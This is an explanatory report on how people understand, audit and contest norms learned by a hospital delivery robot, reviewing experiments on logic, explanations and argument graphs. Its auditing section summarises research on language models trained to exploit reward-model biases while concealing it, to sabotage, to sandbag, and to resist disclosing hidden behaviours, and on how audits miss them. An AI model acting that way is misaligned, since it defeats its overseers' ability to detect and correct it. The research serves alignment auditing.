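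The hospital's best option is probably to use both methods. Staff could write down the few priorities that no number of minor points should outweigh, such as never guessing about preparation for a scan, and let a majority vote settle the rest. Patients would then know which principle comes first. A model would still have to decide when that principle applies. The models in Clifford and colleagues' tests disagreed about this in about one case in six.

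## Experiments on whether people can use formal and written explanations

Patients and staff have to work out what the hospital's priorities mean for them, whether the priorities are written down or drawn as a graph. Alcaraz never tested ARIA's explanations on readers, and many other designers of learned norms haven't tested theirs either. But other researchers have given people logical rules, written explanations and diagrams of arguments, and measured how well they could use them. People often did worse than the designers of these formats tend to assume, although some of the tasks were harder than anything a patient would face at the lift.

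### Checking a robot's rules

Roboticists often write rules for machines in signal temporal logic (STL), which describes how quantities may change over time. The operator **G** means "at every moment in this interval" and **F** means "at some moment in this interval". A designer might give the hospital robot these two rules, with times in seconds:

**G**[0, 60] (stretcher waiting → robot outside the patient lift)

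**F**[0, 300] (robot on the fourth floor)

Together the two rules keep the robot out of a waiting stretcher's way for one minute and get it to the fourth floor within five minutes. After the first minute, though, the robot may go in ahead of a stretcher. A reader who pictures an ordinary trip will miss this problem, and will notice it only if she looks for trips that obey both rules and still turn out badly.

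In 2023, Siu and colleagues tested this skill with a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each of their 62 participants saw 30 starting positions, each with a rule for the blue team. They had to decide whether blue would win with every plan that obeyed the rule, could lose with some, or had no plan that could obey it. The rule appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants earned $5, plus 67 cents for each correct answer.

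Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%, but approving every rule without reading it would give about 50%, because half of the rules were good.

The format made no significant difference to scores, even though participants preferred the English text, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main difficulty. The length and nesting of the rules had no significant effect either, but mistakes were slightly more common on the complex rules, and all the rules were fairly short (17 to 49 symbols).

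### A bias towards approval

Participants were mostly right about good rules and mostly wrong about rules that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. For an auditor, approving a bad rule is worse than rejecting a good one, because a bad rule may leave a patient waiting on a stretcher, while rejecting a good one loses the hospital some time.

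Thirteen participants were familiar with formal methods, the branch of computer science that STL belongs to. Participants with more familiarity scored somewhat higher (a rank correlation of 0.28), but these thirteen were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The hospital would therefore learn little by asking an expert how sure she was. However, the group was small, and its members may not have usually looked for faults in finished rules as part of their work.

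Earlier research also casts doubt on training as a remedy. Siu and colleagues recount experiments from the 1990s in which computer scientists trained in a specification language called Z fell back on everyday reasoning, especially when a formula referred to things in the real world. Years of experience predicted their accuracy better than the type of training did. Readers of a rule about stretchers and medicine could easily rely on what they already believe about hospitals.

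The 25 papers that Siu and colleagues reviewed did not test their rules on outside readers, and they made little use of research on how people reason. Three cited social science to support their claims, but none built it into their methods.

The experiment was demanding because participants were new to the game, did not know how many of the rules would be faulty, and had to consider every plan a rule allowed. It is a fair test of what an auditor does, but a patient who asks about one trip needs to understand much less.

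### Twice the time for much the same score

In 2024, Siu and colleagues, led by Isabelle Hurley, ran a follow-up to test whether practice would help. They recruited 55 people for a similar game, in which a blue piece had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming too close to a red one. Each person judged ten rules, this time with only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50% on average.

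One group simply answered. The other two had to draw paths on the grid first. They needed three winning paths that obeyed the rule to approve it, or one losing path to reject it. For one of these groups, software checked whether each path obeyed the rule. Four other participants thought aloud and were not part of the comparison.

| Group | People | Gave up | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
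| Answer only | 17 | 4 | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw paths, no feedback | 18 | 3 | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw paths, with feedback | 16 | 1 | 67% | 40 minutes |

The scores and times exclude the eight people who gave up, whom the researchers identified afterwards from their answers and the time they spent. The overall average score was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the groups did not differ significantly. But with about 15 people each, the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit. Given that much variation between people, an experiment would need about 140 participants per group to detect a five-point difference reliably.

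Without feedback, 34% of the paths people drew broke the rule they were supposed to obey. But drawing correct paths didn't reliably lead to the right verdict. When a rule was bad, the people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it. They had understood the rule well enough to follow it, but hadn't found a path that would have shown it was bad. Accuracy on good and bad rules didn't differ significantly this time, so the bias towards approval may depend on the task.

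One participant imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. An auditor at the hospital could similarly imagine a robot that wanted to delay stretchers and ask whether the rule would stop it. The researchers also suggest having software generate borderline cases for people to examine. They further suggest testing whether lawyers or compliance officers, who look for loopholes professionally, do better than experts in logic.

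### "Until" and "always"

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a simpler relative of STL, without measured quantities or clock times. Two LTL researchers once heard a roboticist make a mistake while introducing it to an audience that knew something about the subject, and nobody corrected it. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) then ran four rounds of surveys to learn which mistakes people make. The first, with 90 students, helped produce the questions. The other three tested 57 students, 29 researchers and 11 students who thought aloud. All of them had studied or used LTL before.

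The questions used short formulas and concerned a panel of coloured lights or a toy-like locomotive. Some required translation from LTL into English, and others from English into LTL.

| Participants | Wrong when reading a formula | Wrong when writing one |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always". Suppose the ward sister wants a stretcher to go first and writes "stretcher waiting → robot stays out". In LTL, a formula without "always" applies only to the first moment, so the robot could ignore every stretcher that arrived later. She would probably think it obvious that the rule keeps applying, and so would a person reading it.

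Replacing symbols with English words can introduce new misunderstandings. In LTL, "the robot waits until the stretcher leaves" guarantees that the stretcher will leave at some point, whereas in everyday English a person can wait until a bus comes without any promise that it will. About half of the 57 students missed this guarantee when they read and translated such formulas. The operator for "in the next state" caused a similar problem in a version of the language that called it "after", and the researchers renamed it "next_state".

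In a third type of question, participants judged whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a formula. Only 82 of 728 answers, about 11%, showed one of the misconceptions. This task is closer to what a patient does when she asks about a single trip, so the result is encouraging, though untrained readers might do much worse. Siu and colleagues reanalysed these answers and found signs that people had more trouble with sequences that broke a formula than with ones that satisfied it.

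### Explanations that language models rated highly

The hospital can't expect visitors to read temporal logic, so it might use a language model to explain its robot's rule in plain English. Ai and colleagues tested this with a system called LENS, in which one program learns a strategy as a set of logical rules and several language models then turn the rules into prose.

The strategy was for finding a faulty part in an electrical circuit. The best test is the one that divides the suspected parts most evenly, because either result then eliminates half of them. If a share p of the suspects is on one side, the test is worth

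H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With eight suspects, a test that divides them four and four gives 1 bit of information, and one that divides them two and six gives 0.81. Participants chose tests in 15 problems and received a score for each, scaled so that the best available test counted as 1. Five problems were about circuits. The other ten were about blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list, and were included to see whether people could transfer the strategy.

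Ai and colleagues recruited 150 people online and excluded six for taking too long. Among the remaining 144 people, 40 learned from examples alone, 62 also read the LENS explanations, and 42 read shorter ones by experts. In the preregistered analyses, the groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). By this test the explanations had no demonstrable effect, so LENS did not meet Michie's standard for ultra-strong learning.

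The expert text showed a benefit only in exploratory analyses, which the researchers devised afterwards. They divided people by how well they did on their first trial. Among the 56 who started well, readers of the expert text scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than people who had no explanation, and they beat readers of the LENS text by nearly as much. The result is plausible but fragile, because the groups had fewer than 20 people on average and were sorted by a single trial. The researchers also tried dividing participants by reading time, and enough divisions of this kind will usually produce a difference somewhere.

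Ai and colleagues suspect that the LENS explanations were too long and overwhelmed people. Length may well matter, but the two sets of explanations also differed in author and wording, so the trial can't separate the effects of these differences.

The language-model judges had rated LENS higher than handwritten templates from earlier projects. But nobody compared how much people learned from each, because the templates explained a game and an algorithm, and the human trial taught neither. When the researchers checked the top-rated explanations for one task, they found that some ignored the structure of the circuit, which is a critical error. For a hospital that plans to rely on such judges, this is more worrying than the missing comparison.

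### When an argument is defended

In the robot's graph, a waiting stretcher defeats the exception for urgent medicine (U), so the argument for leaving the lift free (N) is accepted again, as fully as if it had never been challenged. Researchers call this reinstatement and have tested whether ordinary readers agree with it.

Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested how people respond to everyday arguments. In one example, the first argument is that Mary doesn't limit her phone use, so she has a large bill. The objection is that she has a speech disorder, so she does limit it. The reply is that she is a singer, so she has no speech disorder. People's acceptance of the claim about the bill fell when they saw the objection and partly recovered when they saw the reply. *New experiments on reinstatement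 and gradual acceptability of arguments* (2021) replicated the partial recovery. Its participants also gave similar ratings whether they saw the arguments one by one or all at once.

Partial recovery may be enough for a simple decision, since the robot stays out of the lift either way. But a visitor who has heard about urgent medicine may think the stretcher only narrowly took priority, when the rule leaves no doubt that it does.

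*Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation* (Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment with worse results. The researchers showed 1,048 people in Britain and the United States three arguments and asked them to rate each from 1 to 5. In one version, A was "It's not going to rain today", B pointed to the clouds, and C replied that clouds of this type don't produce rain. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it rated C at least as high as A, and A higher than B. Depending on the group, between 10.3% and 16.5% of people answered correctly.

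Three ratings chosen at random would fit the predicted pattern 16% of the time, because 20 of the 125 possible combinations fit it. So the theory predicted people's ratings no better than chance, although the ratings weren't random. In the version about rain, the average ratings without a diagram were 4.14 for C, 3.16 for B and 2.30 for A, so people rated the defended argument, A, lowest.

The wording may explain much of this. A was a bare assertion, while B and C came with reasons, and people could reasonably prefer supported arguments. Each participant also saw only one scenario and spent an average of 100 seconds on the whole questionnaire. The result doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, which looked at how ratings of the first argument changed, because a defence can raise an argument's rating and still leave it below its attacker's.

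The hospital's N is also stated without a reason, while U comes with one. A notice would probably work better if it included a reason in N too, such as "This lift is for patients who can't use the stairs". It should also say outright that the robot will wait, so that readers don't have to work out that an objection to an exception restores the rule.

### What a diagram adds

The case for argument graphs assumes that people can see more in a diagram than in the text. *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics* (Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic, 2022) offers some support for this. The study recruited 98 master's students in Belgrade, nearly all women, and gave them all a short tutorial with diagrams. In the 16 tasks that followed, 57 students saw the arguments with a graph and 41 saw only the text. (The paper's tables swap these two numbers,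 but its percentages fit only the group sizes given here.) The table shows how often the students' ratings agreed with five principles of the formal theory.

| Principle | Text only | Text and graph |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated arguments don't change a ranking | 73.1% | 88.8% |
| Two graphs of the same shape get the same ranking, whatever their subject | 24.9% | 63.5% |
| Arguments in equivalent positions get equal ratings | 71.5% | 91.4% |
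| An argument without attackers beats any that has one | 47.3% | 73.0% |
| An argument without attackers gets the top rating | 38.8% | 57.2% |

The graph helped with every principle. But agreement with the theory isn't always a sign of good judgement. An argument may have no attackers because nobody has thought of an objection, so it is sensible for a reader not to accept it fully. Vesic and colleagues suspect that the last principle is too strong.

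None of these tasks measured reinstatement. Petrović and colleagues did measure it, and their graph made no significant difference to reinstatement or to the principle that an argument without attackers should beat one that has them. This may be because their participants had no tutorial. *Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (2026) supports part of this explanation. Across its two experiments, a short tutorial improved performance on several principles, and people who had no graph did better if they drew one. A ready-made graph also helped, but not with reinstatement, which remained difficult.

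A hospital could therefore expect a nurse to read the robot's graph correctly in some respects after a few minutes of instruction. A visitor who first sees the graph on a wall, without that instruction, is most likely to misread the chain from the stretcher to the prohibition.

### Treasure hunters and contradictory records

People seem to do better when they have instructions, time and other people to discuss the answers with. In the technical report *Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks*, Cramer and Guillaume (2019) asked 61 undergraduates to imagine an island whose inhabitants give directions to buried treasure and accuse each other of lying. The students' instructions were to trust every islander unless they had a good reason not to. Each student saw six sets of arguments, as text and as a graph, and marked every argument as accepted, rejected or undecided.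 They discussed the answers in small groups before giving a final individual judgement.

Of these judgements, 86.7% were consistent with the student's other answers; for example, accepting an argument was consistent with rejecting whatever it attacked. The grounded extension, which Alcaraz's program computes, predicted 75% of the judgements. This is a modest result, because the grounded extension leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, and a student who ticked "undecided" every time would have agreed with it on 80% of them.

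Cramer and Guillaume noticed this too. After setting aside 12 students whose answers were often inconsistent, they found that 22 of the remaining 49 never consistently departed from the grounded extension, probably because they chose "undecided" whenever there was some doubt. The other 27 were more willing to give a definite answer. A different theory, CF2, predicted 80% of their answers, compared with 73% for the grounded extension. CF2 takes each loop of attacks separately and considers the different ways of choosing compatible arguments within it.

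The choice of theory can affect what a machine does. Suppose the robot's load is marked urgent, but one record shows that a nurse cancelled the order and another shows that a porter has already delivered it. The records contradict each other, but either one means the load is no longer urgent. Rahwan and colleagues found that in cases with this structure, people accept the original argument about as readily as when a single reply defends it, so they would presumably tell the robot to stay out of the lift. The grounded extension leaves everything undecided, and Alcaraz's judge treats an undecided norm as rejected. The judge would therefore let the robot in unless a ranking of the stakeholders broke the tie.

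When the arguments aren't about invented islands, readers also bring knowledge that the graph leaves out. Vesic and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren in which people mostly agreed with the formal theory, but their departures from it seemed to come from implicit knowledge. *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017), by Polberg and Hunter, reports that people use personal knowledge without necessarily disclosing it, and may see different attacks from those the designer intended. A nurse who knows that the pharmacy marks everything urgent on Fridays will discount U, whatever the diagram shows. Her conclusion may be better than the robot's, but it won't help her predict what the robot will do.

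### Format, training and length

The experiments give no reason to prefer one format for every purpose. People preferred English text to formulas, but it was no easier to check. Diagrams helped people compare arguments but didn't help them follow a defence. Even when a format makes each part clear, readers may still have to combine the parts, and people made mistakes most often when doing this. For the lift, it would be safer to print the outcome for each of the four combinations of cargo and stretcher than to print a rule in any notation from which visitors must work out the outcomes.

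Training has had mixed results, perhaps because the tasks differ so much. A few minutes of instruction can teach someone what an arrow means, but 40 minutes of practice had no clear effect on people's ability to find flaws in a rule, which requires searching through everything the rule permits. A hospital that wants its staff to check the robot's rule should probably give them software that finds suspicious cases and have them judge whether the robot's behaviour in those cases is acceptable.

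The evidence on length is the weakest. Neither experiment with STL found a significant effect of complexity, but both tested a limited range of rules, up to 97 symbols long in the second. In the LENS trial, shorter explanations may have worked better for some learners, but the trial did not isolate length as the cause. None of these experiments shortened one explanation step by step to see when people began to do better or worse.

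### Readers and norms still to test

Most of the participants were students, researchers or volunteers from online and university panels. They worked at a screen or desk, with nothing at stake beyond a small payment or course credit. The studies did not include patients in pain, visitors with poor eyesight or people who speak little of the local language, although a hospital's notices have to work for them too. The trials of rules and written explanations tested people soon after they had read the material, so the results can't show what a patient would remember at her next appointment.

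The rules also differed from social norms in that they governed a playing piece or a panel of lights, not the reader, and each game or circuit had a correct answer that the experimenters knew. None of these experiments used a norm that a machine had inferred from people's conduct, with gaps where the record of that conduct contained no examples. Readers might fully understand such a norm and still assume that somebody had thought about every case it covers.

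The hospital could test its own notice with fairly few visitors. If scores varied as much as they did in the 2024 experiment, two groups of 30 would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about 11 points, but not one of five. The test should also include some notices that describe a bad rule, such as one that sends the robot in ahead of stretchers, and ask visitors whether they would accept the rule. Otherwise, visitors who approved of everything would get full marks.

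## What an auditor can verify about a learned norm

A visitor can understand a notice and still misjudge the robot, because the notice may describe a rule that the robot doesn't follow. The auditor has to establish whether the robot follows the stated norm, even in situations that hardly ever arise. This is harder than the visitor's task, but she has weeks instead of seconds and can usually see more than the notice.

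### Measuring fidelity

The auditor can measure fidelity, the share of cases in which the explanation matches the robot's behaviour. In the same mix of 1,000 arrivals as before, 40 involve urgent medicine, and in 5 of those a stretcher is waiting. This time, according to the hospital's notice, the robot gives way to stretchers, but it doesn't. The notice matches the robot's behaviour in none of the 5 stretcher cases and in 975 of the other 995, or 98%.

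overall fidelity = (975 + 0) ÷ 1,000 = 97.5%

The five failures lower the notice's score by only half a percentage point. Almost any notice would score well on these arrivals. Even "This robot never uses the patient lift" would score 96%, because the robot uses that lift only when it has urgent medicine. An auditor should therefore report fidelity separately for each kind of case, next to the score of the crudest explanation she can think of.

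Permissions are harder to check. If the notice says only that the robot "may" use the patient lift, nothing the robot does can show that the notice is wrong. The auditor has to turn the permission into a prediction about what the robot will do, or find out what the robot treats as permitted.

She also needs enough exceptional cases. If she tests n of them and finds no disagreement, she can be 95% confident that the true rate of disagreement is below

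1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five tests this limit is 45%, so five successes are weak evidence. For 60 tests it is about 5%. It would take about 12,000 arrivals for 60 such cases to occur naturally, so she would do better to stage them with an empty stretcher. She should vary the distance, lighting and number of bystanders, because repeating an identical test 60 times may only show that the robot is consistent.

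An auditor can sometimes confirm fidelity without estimating it. Rago and colleagues distinguish systems that merge an argument graph with the learner, systems in which one passes its output to the other, and systems in which one only approximates the other. If the robot decides by evaluating the graph, the auditor can confirm this in the code, but if someone drew the graph afterwards to approximate a network, she has to measure how well it fits.

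### High accuracy for the wrong reasons

The auditor also needs to know whether the robot learned the porters' reasons or something else that usually gives the same result. Trevor Bench-Capon studied this problem in 1993 with an invented welfare benefit. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) repeated the experiment with modern software and extended it.

The benefit pays for visits to a husband or wife in hospital. An applicant has to meet six conditions:

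- She is at least 60, or he is at least 65.
- The applicant has paid at least four of the last five contributions.
- The applicant is married to the patient.
- The applicant is not absent from the UK.
- The applicant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
- The applicant lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

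Bench-Capon generated 2,400 applicants, half of them eligible, and trained neural networks on the eligibility decisions. Twelve facts about each applicant determined the outcome, and another 52 were irrelevant. The networks classified about 99% of new applicants correctly, but they had not properly learned the conditions on age and distance.

The networks didn't need to learn every condition, because the typical ineligible applicant failed about four at once. In the data as Steging and colleagues reconstructed them, each condition had its own group of ineligible applicants who were certain to fail it, and their other details were random. For example, by a rough calculation, a woman of 40 from the group that failed on age has only a 1.4% chance of meeting the conditions on contributions, marriage, absence and capital, so a network that ignores age will almost always reject her anyway. Bench-Capon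 showed that four of the six conditions were enough to classify 98.95% of cases.

He then generated applicants who failed exactly one condition each. The same networks' accuracy fell to between 72% and 77% on these applicants. A network that applied four conditions perfectly and ignored the other two would have scored 83%.

### A test set for each condition

Steging and colleagues built a separate test set for each of the two suspect conditions. In the age test, every applicant meets the other five conditions, and only age and sex vary. The right answer then depends only on the age condition, so a network can't use the other conditions to find it. The distance test works the same way. The researchers compare this to unit testing, in which programmers check one component of a program at a time.

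The table gives approximate accuracies, averaged over 50 runs. "Overlapping failures" means that ineligible applicants could fail several conditions, as in Bench-Capon's first data.

| Training data | New cases, overlapping failures | New cases, one failure each | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 applicants, overlapping failures | 99% | 72% | 52% | 50% |
| 2,400 applicants, one failure each | 96% | 91% | 86% | 86% |
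| 50,000 applicants, overlapping failures | over 99% | 82% | 63% | 65% |
| 50,000 applicants, one failure each | over 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |

The networks in the first row do very well on ordinary cases but no better than chance on distance. Twenty times as much data of the same kind helped less than 2,400 well-chosen applicants did. This suggests that recording more ordinary trips may not be enough to fix a hospital's robot.

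When Steging and colleagues removed the other four conditions and the irrelevant facts, the networks learned the remaining two almost perfectly. The networks had missed these two earlier because the other four made them nearly redundant, not because they were too difficult to learn.

The researchers found a similar failure in a real body of law, the Dutch rules on when someone must pay for damage. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on about a third of these got 98% to 99% of ordinary test cases right. In 16 other test cases, the only unmet requirement for liability was that the act can be attributed to the person. Steging and colleagues report that the largest network wrongly imposed a duty to pay in 87.5% of these. That doesn't quite fit their reported accuracies of 91% to 94% on the full test of 128 cases, which imply an error rate of roughly 50% to 70% on the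 16. Either error rate means that people who weren't responsible would often have had to pay.

Their general method has three steps. The auditor first checks that overall accuracy is high enough to make the system worth examining. She then asks experts which conditions matter and builds a test set for each. Finally, she checks the accuracy on each set and where the system's answers change, which can show that a network has learned a condition with the wrong threshold. In 1993, even after training on applicants who each failed just one condition, the networks accepted women from about age 45 instead of 60.

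For the hospital robot, one set would vary only the stretcher while the robot carried urgent medicine, and another would vary only the cargo. The auditor should also vary things that ought to make no difference, such as the time of day or the ward that placed the order.

The method depends on somebody knowing the conditions. Steging and colleagues knew them because they wrote the rules that generated their data, but nobody wrote the porters' norm. An auditor can take conditions from the hospital's notice, staff and patients' complaints, but she will miss any that nobody mentions. Researchers who build argument-based learners could also use these tests more often. The *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2023) runs one such learner on 2,000 welfare-benefit cases and reports its accuracy. It leaves a thorough evaluation of the learner's reasons out of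 scope, although the data exist for that purpose.

### Outputs, training data and internals

Condition tests need only what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls black-box access, which lets an auditor give a system inputs and analyse its outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights, architecture and internal activity. "Outside-the-box" access covers material such as training data, source code, documentation and logs.

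The meaning of "grey-box" is less settled. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it to mean a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it to mean access to the logs and settings of a deployed system, without the weights or training data. An auditor should therefore list what she had access to instead of relying on a label such as "grey-box".

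With outputs alone, the auditor can prove the notice wrong by staging a single trip on which the robot goes in ahead of a stretcher. To prove it right, she would have to cover every relevant situation. She can come close to this for a rule with two conditions, but not for a language model that accepts any text. *Expanding External Access* points out that sampling can't efficiently cover so many inputs, so the results depend on the techniques the evaluator uses.

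An auditor can check which parts of a norm have any support in the training data. For example, the log of 100 trips used earlier has no trip with both urgent medicine and a stretcher, so the robot didn't copy what it does in that case from a porter. But the data don't determine what a model learned from them, and someone can deliberately make them uninformative. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang et al., 2026) describes an attack in which the training data are either harmless or encrypted, so a person reading them might notice nothing wrong.

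If the robot consults a short list of rules, an auditor with access to its internals can verify the norm by reading the list. In a neural network, she is more likely to find a pattern of activity that accompanies a behaviour. She then has to test whether changing that pattern changes the behaviour.

Few outside auditors get this far. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that access to leading AI systems depends on the developer's discretion and often stops at outputs. Developers don't see everything either, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that controlled tests miss. In the hospital, the manufacturer may have the weights and the hospital may have the logs, but only the porters know what happens at the lift door on a busy day.

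### Searching for a hidden objective

Condition tests help little if the auditor doesn't know which condition to test. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked four teams of people to investigate a language model with a hidden objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trained the model and repeats the procedure with an openly available one.

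The model's objective was to exploit the biases of the reward models used in training. The developers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 of these biases, such as supposedly giving higher scores to answers that recommend films or include needless decimal places. They then trained it to act on the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it might end an explanation of photosynthesis by recommending a documentary. Each habit looks harmless, and an auditor has to work out that one rule explains them all.

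*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes giving the same task to AI agents. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and a system that pooled many agents' findings succeeded 42% of the time. Tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data were key to success. Anthropic had used this exercise to develop the agents, so these figures may overstate how well they would do on other models.

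The replica was harder to audit from its outputs. Two unusual ways of prompting the original model had revealed something about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, but they revealed almost nothing when used on the replica. The researchers learned more by looking inside the replica, where they found a feature that became active when it recommended films, added decimals or followed several of its other habits. The feature also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers didn't test whether it would have led an auditor to the objective.

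### The audits of 2026

*AuditBench* turns such exercises into a repeatable test. It consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator examines each model and makes ten guesses, and succeeds if any of them is right. This is a generous standard, because a hospital that received ten suspected rules from an auditor would still have to check which, if any, were correct.

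The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58%, using only the target's outputs: a second model wrote many passages for the target to continue. Tools for examining or altering internals helped with some of the easier models, but the investigator did slightly worse with them than without them on models with the stronger training against disclosure.

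This seems to contradict the 2025 result, but the models and tools were different, and the investigator often made poor use of good evidence. In one case, internal features pointed to competitive programming, where the target had learned to cheat on tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Deeper access helps only if the auditor can form the right hypothesis from what she finds.

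People still seem to matter in auditing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two that had no such training. A researcher using an automated auditor correctly identified all five within two hours. The automated auditor's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. As with the hospital's notice, the average hid the most important cases. The automated auditor had flagged the other two saboteurs in individual conversations, but its summary of about 2,100 conversations left that evidence out. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

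The saboteurs had no training in concealment, so this test was fairly easy. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder one, in which auditors looked for models that deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities. The auditors couldn't reliably tell these models from harmless ones, even with access to the models' internals, and being allowed to train the models helped only a little. Harmless quirks caused many of the false alarms.

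### A model's own account of its rules

An auditor could also ask the model what rule it follows. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) cautions that language models' explanations are often plausible but may be unrelated to the computation behind a decision. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) showed with two versions of GPT-4o that such explanations can still contain real information.

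Researchers trained models to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, was looking for a flat, and had randomly assigned weights for five attributes such as ceiling height. The models saw 50 of each character's choices but never the weights. The researchers then estimated the models' weights from new choices the models made, and separately asked the models to state those weights. The stated and estimated weights had a correlation of about 0.5. After the researchers trained the models on accurate reports of the weights for half of the characters, the correlation for the other half rose to about 0.75. Models that had not learned the characters' preferences stated weights with almost no correlation, so common sense can't explain the result. But even a correlation of 0.75 leaves over 40% of the variation in the weights unexplained, and some stated weights could be badly wrong.

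Shenoy and colleagues trained an add-on, called an introspection adapter, that makes a model describe its own learned behaviour. An investigator with this tool succeeded on 59% of the *AuditBench* runs. On the replica from the 2025 exercise, the adapter brought out 16 of the 52 habits, compared with 2 without it, but the replica's answers never included the objective behind them. The adapter also produced many false alarms. Descriptions of concealing abilities, or something similar, appeared in 33% of answers from two models that did conceal them, but also in 15.8% of answers from comparable models that did not.

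*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) presents a method that trains a new adapter for each model, using that model and its training data. The method detected all seven hidden behaviours tested. When an earlier adapter missed a behaviour, over 95% of its answers described a wrong one, and nothing in the answers would have warned the auditor. The new method roughly halves the rate of these false descriptions.

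A model's silence about a behaviour also doesn't prove that the behaviour is absent. In *AuditBench*, models that had learned a behaviour from documents about it disclosed it in response to more than half of the test prompts. After the stronger training against disclosure, they disclosed it in response to under 2%, although they still had the behaviour. Models with nothing to conceal can also be wrong about their rules. Li and colleagues found that the stronger models' stated norms stopped improving well short of full accuracy, while the models kept breaking the real norms.

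A model's statement is therefore a good source of hypotheses but poor evidence that they are true. If the robot's software reports that it gives way to stretchers, the auditor should add this to her list of claims and test it with the empty stretcher.

### The audit record

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as judging a specific claim against evidence, within a stated scope and by stated criteria. For the lift, the claim would be the exact wording of the notice, and the scope would be one version of the robot's software in one building. The criterion might be agreement in at least 95% of trials for every combination of cargo and stretcher. The core of the record could then be short, as in this invented example, which combines the porters' log with 240 staged trials.

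| Load | Stretcher waiting | Porters' trips in the log | Staged trials | Trials that match the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 84 | 60 | 59 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 12 | 60 | 59 |
| Urgent | No | 4 | 60 | 58 |
| Urgent | Yes | 0 | 60 | 0 |

The notice has a fidelity of about 98% when these trials are weighted by how often each situation arose among the 1,000 arrivals. It still fails the auditor's criterion, because it fails in the situation in the last row, where no porter ever showed the robot what to do.

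Another auditor would need some further entries to repeat the work or disagree with it:

- what each term means in the software, such as the box on the order form that makes a load "urgent"
- where each clause came from, whether the porters' trips, a written instruction or the learner's preference for short rules
- everything the auditor had access to, and what she asked for and didn't get
- how she chose the test cases, with the individual results as well as the averages
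- other norms that fit the same results, and the situations that would tell them apart
- any statements by the model about its own rules, with the outcome of the tests they prompted
- the changes that would make the audit out of date, such as retraining or a new lift.

The hospital also has to preserve the evidence. If it overwrites the robot's weights at every update and deletes the logs after a month, an auditor who arrives in the spring can test the current robot, but she can't establish which norm was in force when a patient was left waiting in January. If the hospital kept a dated copy of each version with the log it learned from, she could run the January version again.

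## Challenging and correcting a learned norm

An audit can show that the hospital's notice is wrong about stretchers, but the robot will keep making patients wait until somebody changes its behaviour. Contestability means that an affected person can challenge part of a decision and, if the challenge succeeds, change the outcome. This requires that a patient can find the part she disagrees with and that the hospital can alter it.

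### What a patient can dispute

Suppose the robot took a box of antibiotics into the patient lift while a patient lay on a stretcher outside. She could object in four ways, and each requires different information.

| Challenge | What she might say | What the hospital must show her |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | "Those antibiotics weren't urgent." | What the robot recorded on that trip, and what counts as "urgent" |
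| An exception | "Medicine shouldn't get priority when a stretcher is waiting." | All the exceptions, including any that didn't apply to her |
| The priority between reasons | "My scan mattered more than that delivery." | The reasons on both sides, how the robot ranks or weighs them, and who decided that |
| The norm itself | "Robots should stay out of patient lifts altogether." | The general rule, where it came from, what it is for and who can change it |

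Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, propose a similar list for systems that rank options. Users should be able to question whether a piece of evidence is true, how much weight it gets, and the final ranking. They also require that new evidence for an option never lower its rank, so a person who adds an argument knows which direction it can move the result.

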